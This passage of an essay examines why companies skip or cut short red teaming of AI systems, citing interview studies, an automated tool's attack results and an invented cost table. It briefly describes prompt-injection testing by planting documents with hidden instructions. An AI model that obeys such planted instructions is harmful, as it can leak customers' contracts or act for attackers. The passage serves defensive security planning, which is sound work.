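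Older interviews support this. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. But they also thought about security across a whole workflow, while most academic research concentrated on individual models. The intrusions at McKinsey and LiteLLM make that wider view look sensible.

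Testing is getting faster, at least for simple tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a tool that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. Its developers say this work normally takes weeks. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and the tool classified 232 findings as critical. People still have to check those findings and fix the faults. The test also covered only a model, not a company's complete system with its own documents and access rules. Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which some considered inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

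Some companies expect their suppliers to handle security. In the interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some participants were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, regardless of who had supplied the data or built the other parts. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model, through vague prompt instructions, or to users who can't judge the risks. Relying on a supplier is reasonable for the parts the supplier controls, but not for the manufacturer's own document store.

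Even when a company accepts that testing is its own job, it may find that no department wants to do it. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* described compliance teams with little connection to daily operations, and departments that wanted somebody else to maintain the compliance records. Similarly, a security team may test a chatbot's login page but consider the model the data scientists' responsibility, while the data scientists measure the model's accuracy and assume that the security team has dealt with attackers. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, reports that when several frameworks apply, it can be unclear who answers for a model's behaviour, approves its updates or verifies its origin.

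Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, studied this problem by having a language model play four roles at a lender, from a senior executive to the owner of an AI system. In 120 answers, the simulated employees could usually turn the NIST framework into tasks for their own role, but they had more trouble getting the results to someone with the authority to change anything. A language model also scored the answers, and the researchers do not claim to predict how real employees behave, so the result is a plausible hypothesis to test in real companies.

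### Unwelcome findings

A test can also cause trouble for the people who commissioned it. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, 11 participants said red teaming took place after the software was built, and 4 said it happened just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage is expensive and means missing a deadline. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another team found it could pause the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system, and its managers ordered it to stop the attacks.

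These accounts come from organisations that do carry out red teaming, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. The accounts explain why a test might come late or end early better than they explain why a company never starts one. The managers also seem to have feared delay and embarrassment more than a written record of the flaws.

The law could give companies a reason to avoid having test results on record. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Adopting a framework can therefore have legal value even if nobody attacks the system. But if a company tests its system and finds a flaw it can't afford to fix, a customer's lawyer might later use the report to argue that its controls were inadequate.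 This is a plausible reason to avoid testing, but neither Choi's example nor the interviews show that a company has done so for this reason.

Auditors can also push companies towards testing, because a company can't answer a request for attack results with a memo. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), based on six interviews and 14 survey responses, lists the difficulty of defending AI to an auditor among the main barriers to using it. The practitioners wanted adversarial tests before they expanded their use of AI.

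Several of these reasons have little to do with compliance. A company that lacks skills or money, trusts its supplier or hasn't decided who is responsible may skip testing whether or not it follows a framework. Compliance is more likely to be the cause when vague wording, a document-based audit or legal protection lets a company claim the benefits of security without looking for flaws.

### When other measures should come first

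Skipping a red-team exercise can also be the right decision. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes many practical failures of language model systems to familiar problems such as excessive permissions, weak input checks and missing logs. A company can fix many of these without specialists in AI attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey from before AI agents were common, found that attacks on machine learning were rarer than other security incidents.

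Suppose a wholesaler buys a ready-made chatbot that answers questions from public product manuals but can't read internal files or send messages. For $20,000 a year, the wholesaler could require a second login factor, install updates faster and remove old accounts. For the same amount, it could hire a red team to attack the chatbot and then fix the flaws the team finds. The table compares this company with one whose assistant can read customer contracts and send email. All the figures are invented.

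| Yearly figures | Chatbot with public manuals | Assistant with contracts and email |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from ordinary intrusions | 10% × $600,000 = $60,000 | 10% × $600,000 = $60,000 |
| Saved by basic measures that halve this risk | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss from attacks through the AI | 2% × $150,000 = $3,000 | 10% × $800,000 = $80,000 |
| Saved by red teaming and repairs that remove 60% of this risk | $1,800 | $48,000 |

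The wholesaler should choose the basic measures, which save $10,000 more than they cost. The red-team exercise would cost $18,200 more than it saved. Even a $2,000 automated scan that removed 30% of the risk would save only $900.

For the company with the more powerful assistant, both investments are worthwhile, but their benefits overlap. If the company first limits which contracts the assistant can read, a successful attack might cost $400,000 instead of $800,000. The red team would then save $24,000, only slightly more than its price. The team would also be testing a better-protected system, and could spend its time on problems that the company's staff had not already found.

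With these assumptions, a red-team exercise pays for itself when the expected loss from attacks through the AI exceeds about $33,000 a year ($20,000 divided by 0.6). The yearly chance of a successful attack would have to be at least about 4% if an attack costs $800,000, or 22% if it costs $150,000.

A company that has never attacked its own assistant can only guess these probabilities. Before ruling out a full exercise, it could spend an afternoon planting a few documents that contain hidden instructions, and raise its estimate if the assistant follows them. It should also repeat the calculation whenever it gives the assistant new data or tools, because a single settings change could move the wholesaler's harmless chatbot from the first column to the second.

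The calculation also includes only the company's own losses. If contracts leak, the customers named in them may lose money that the company never has to repay, and a liability shield like Ohio's could increase these uncompensated losses. A test that isn't worth $20,000 to the company may therefore be worth much more to its customers, who could require it in their contracts.
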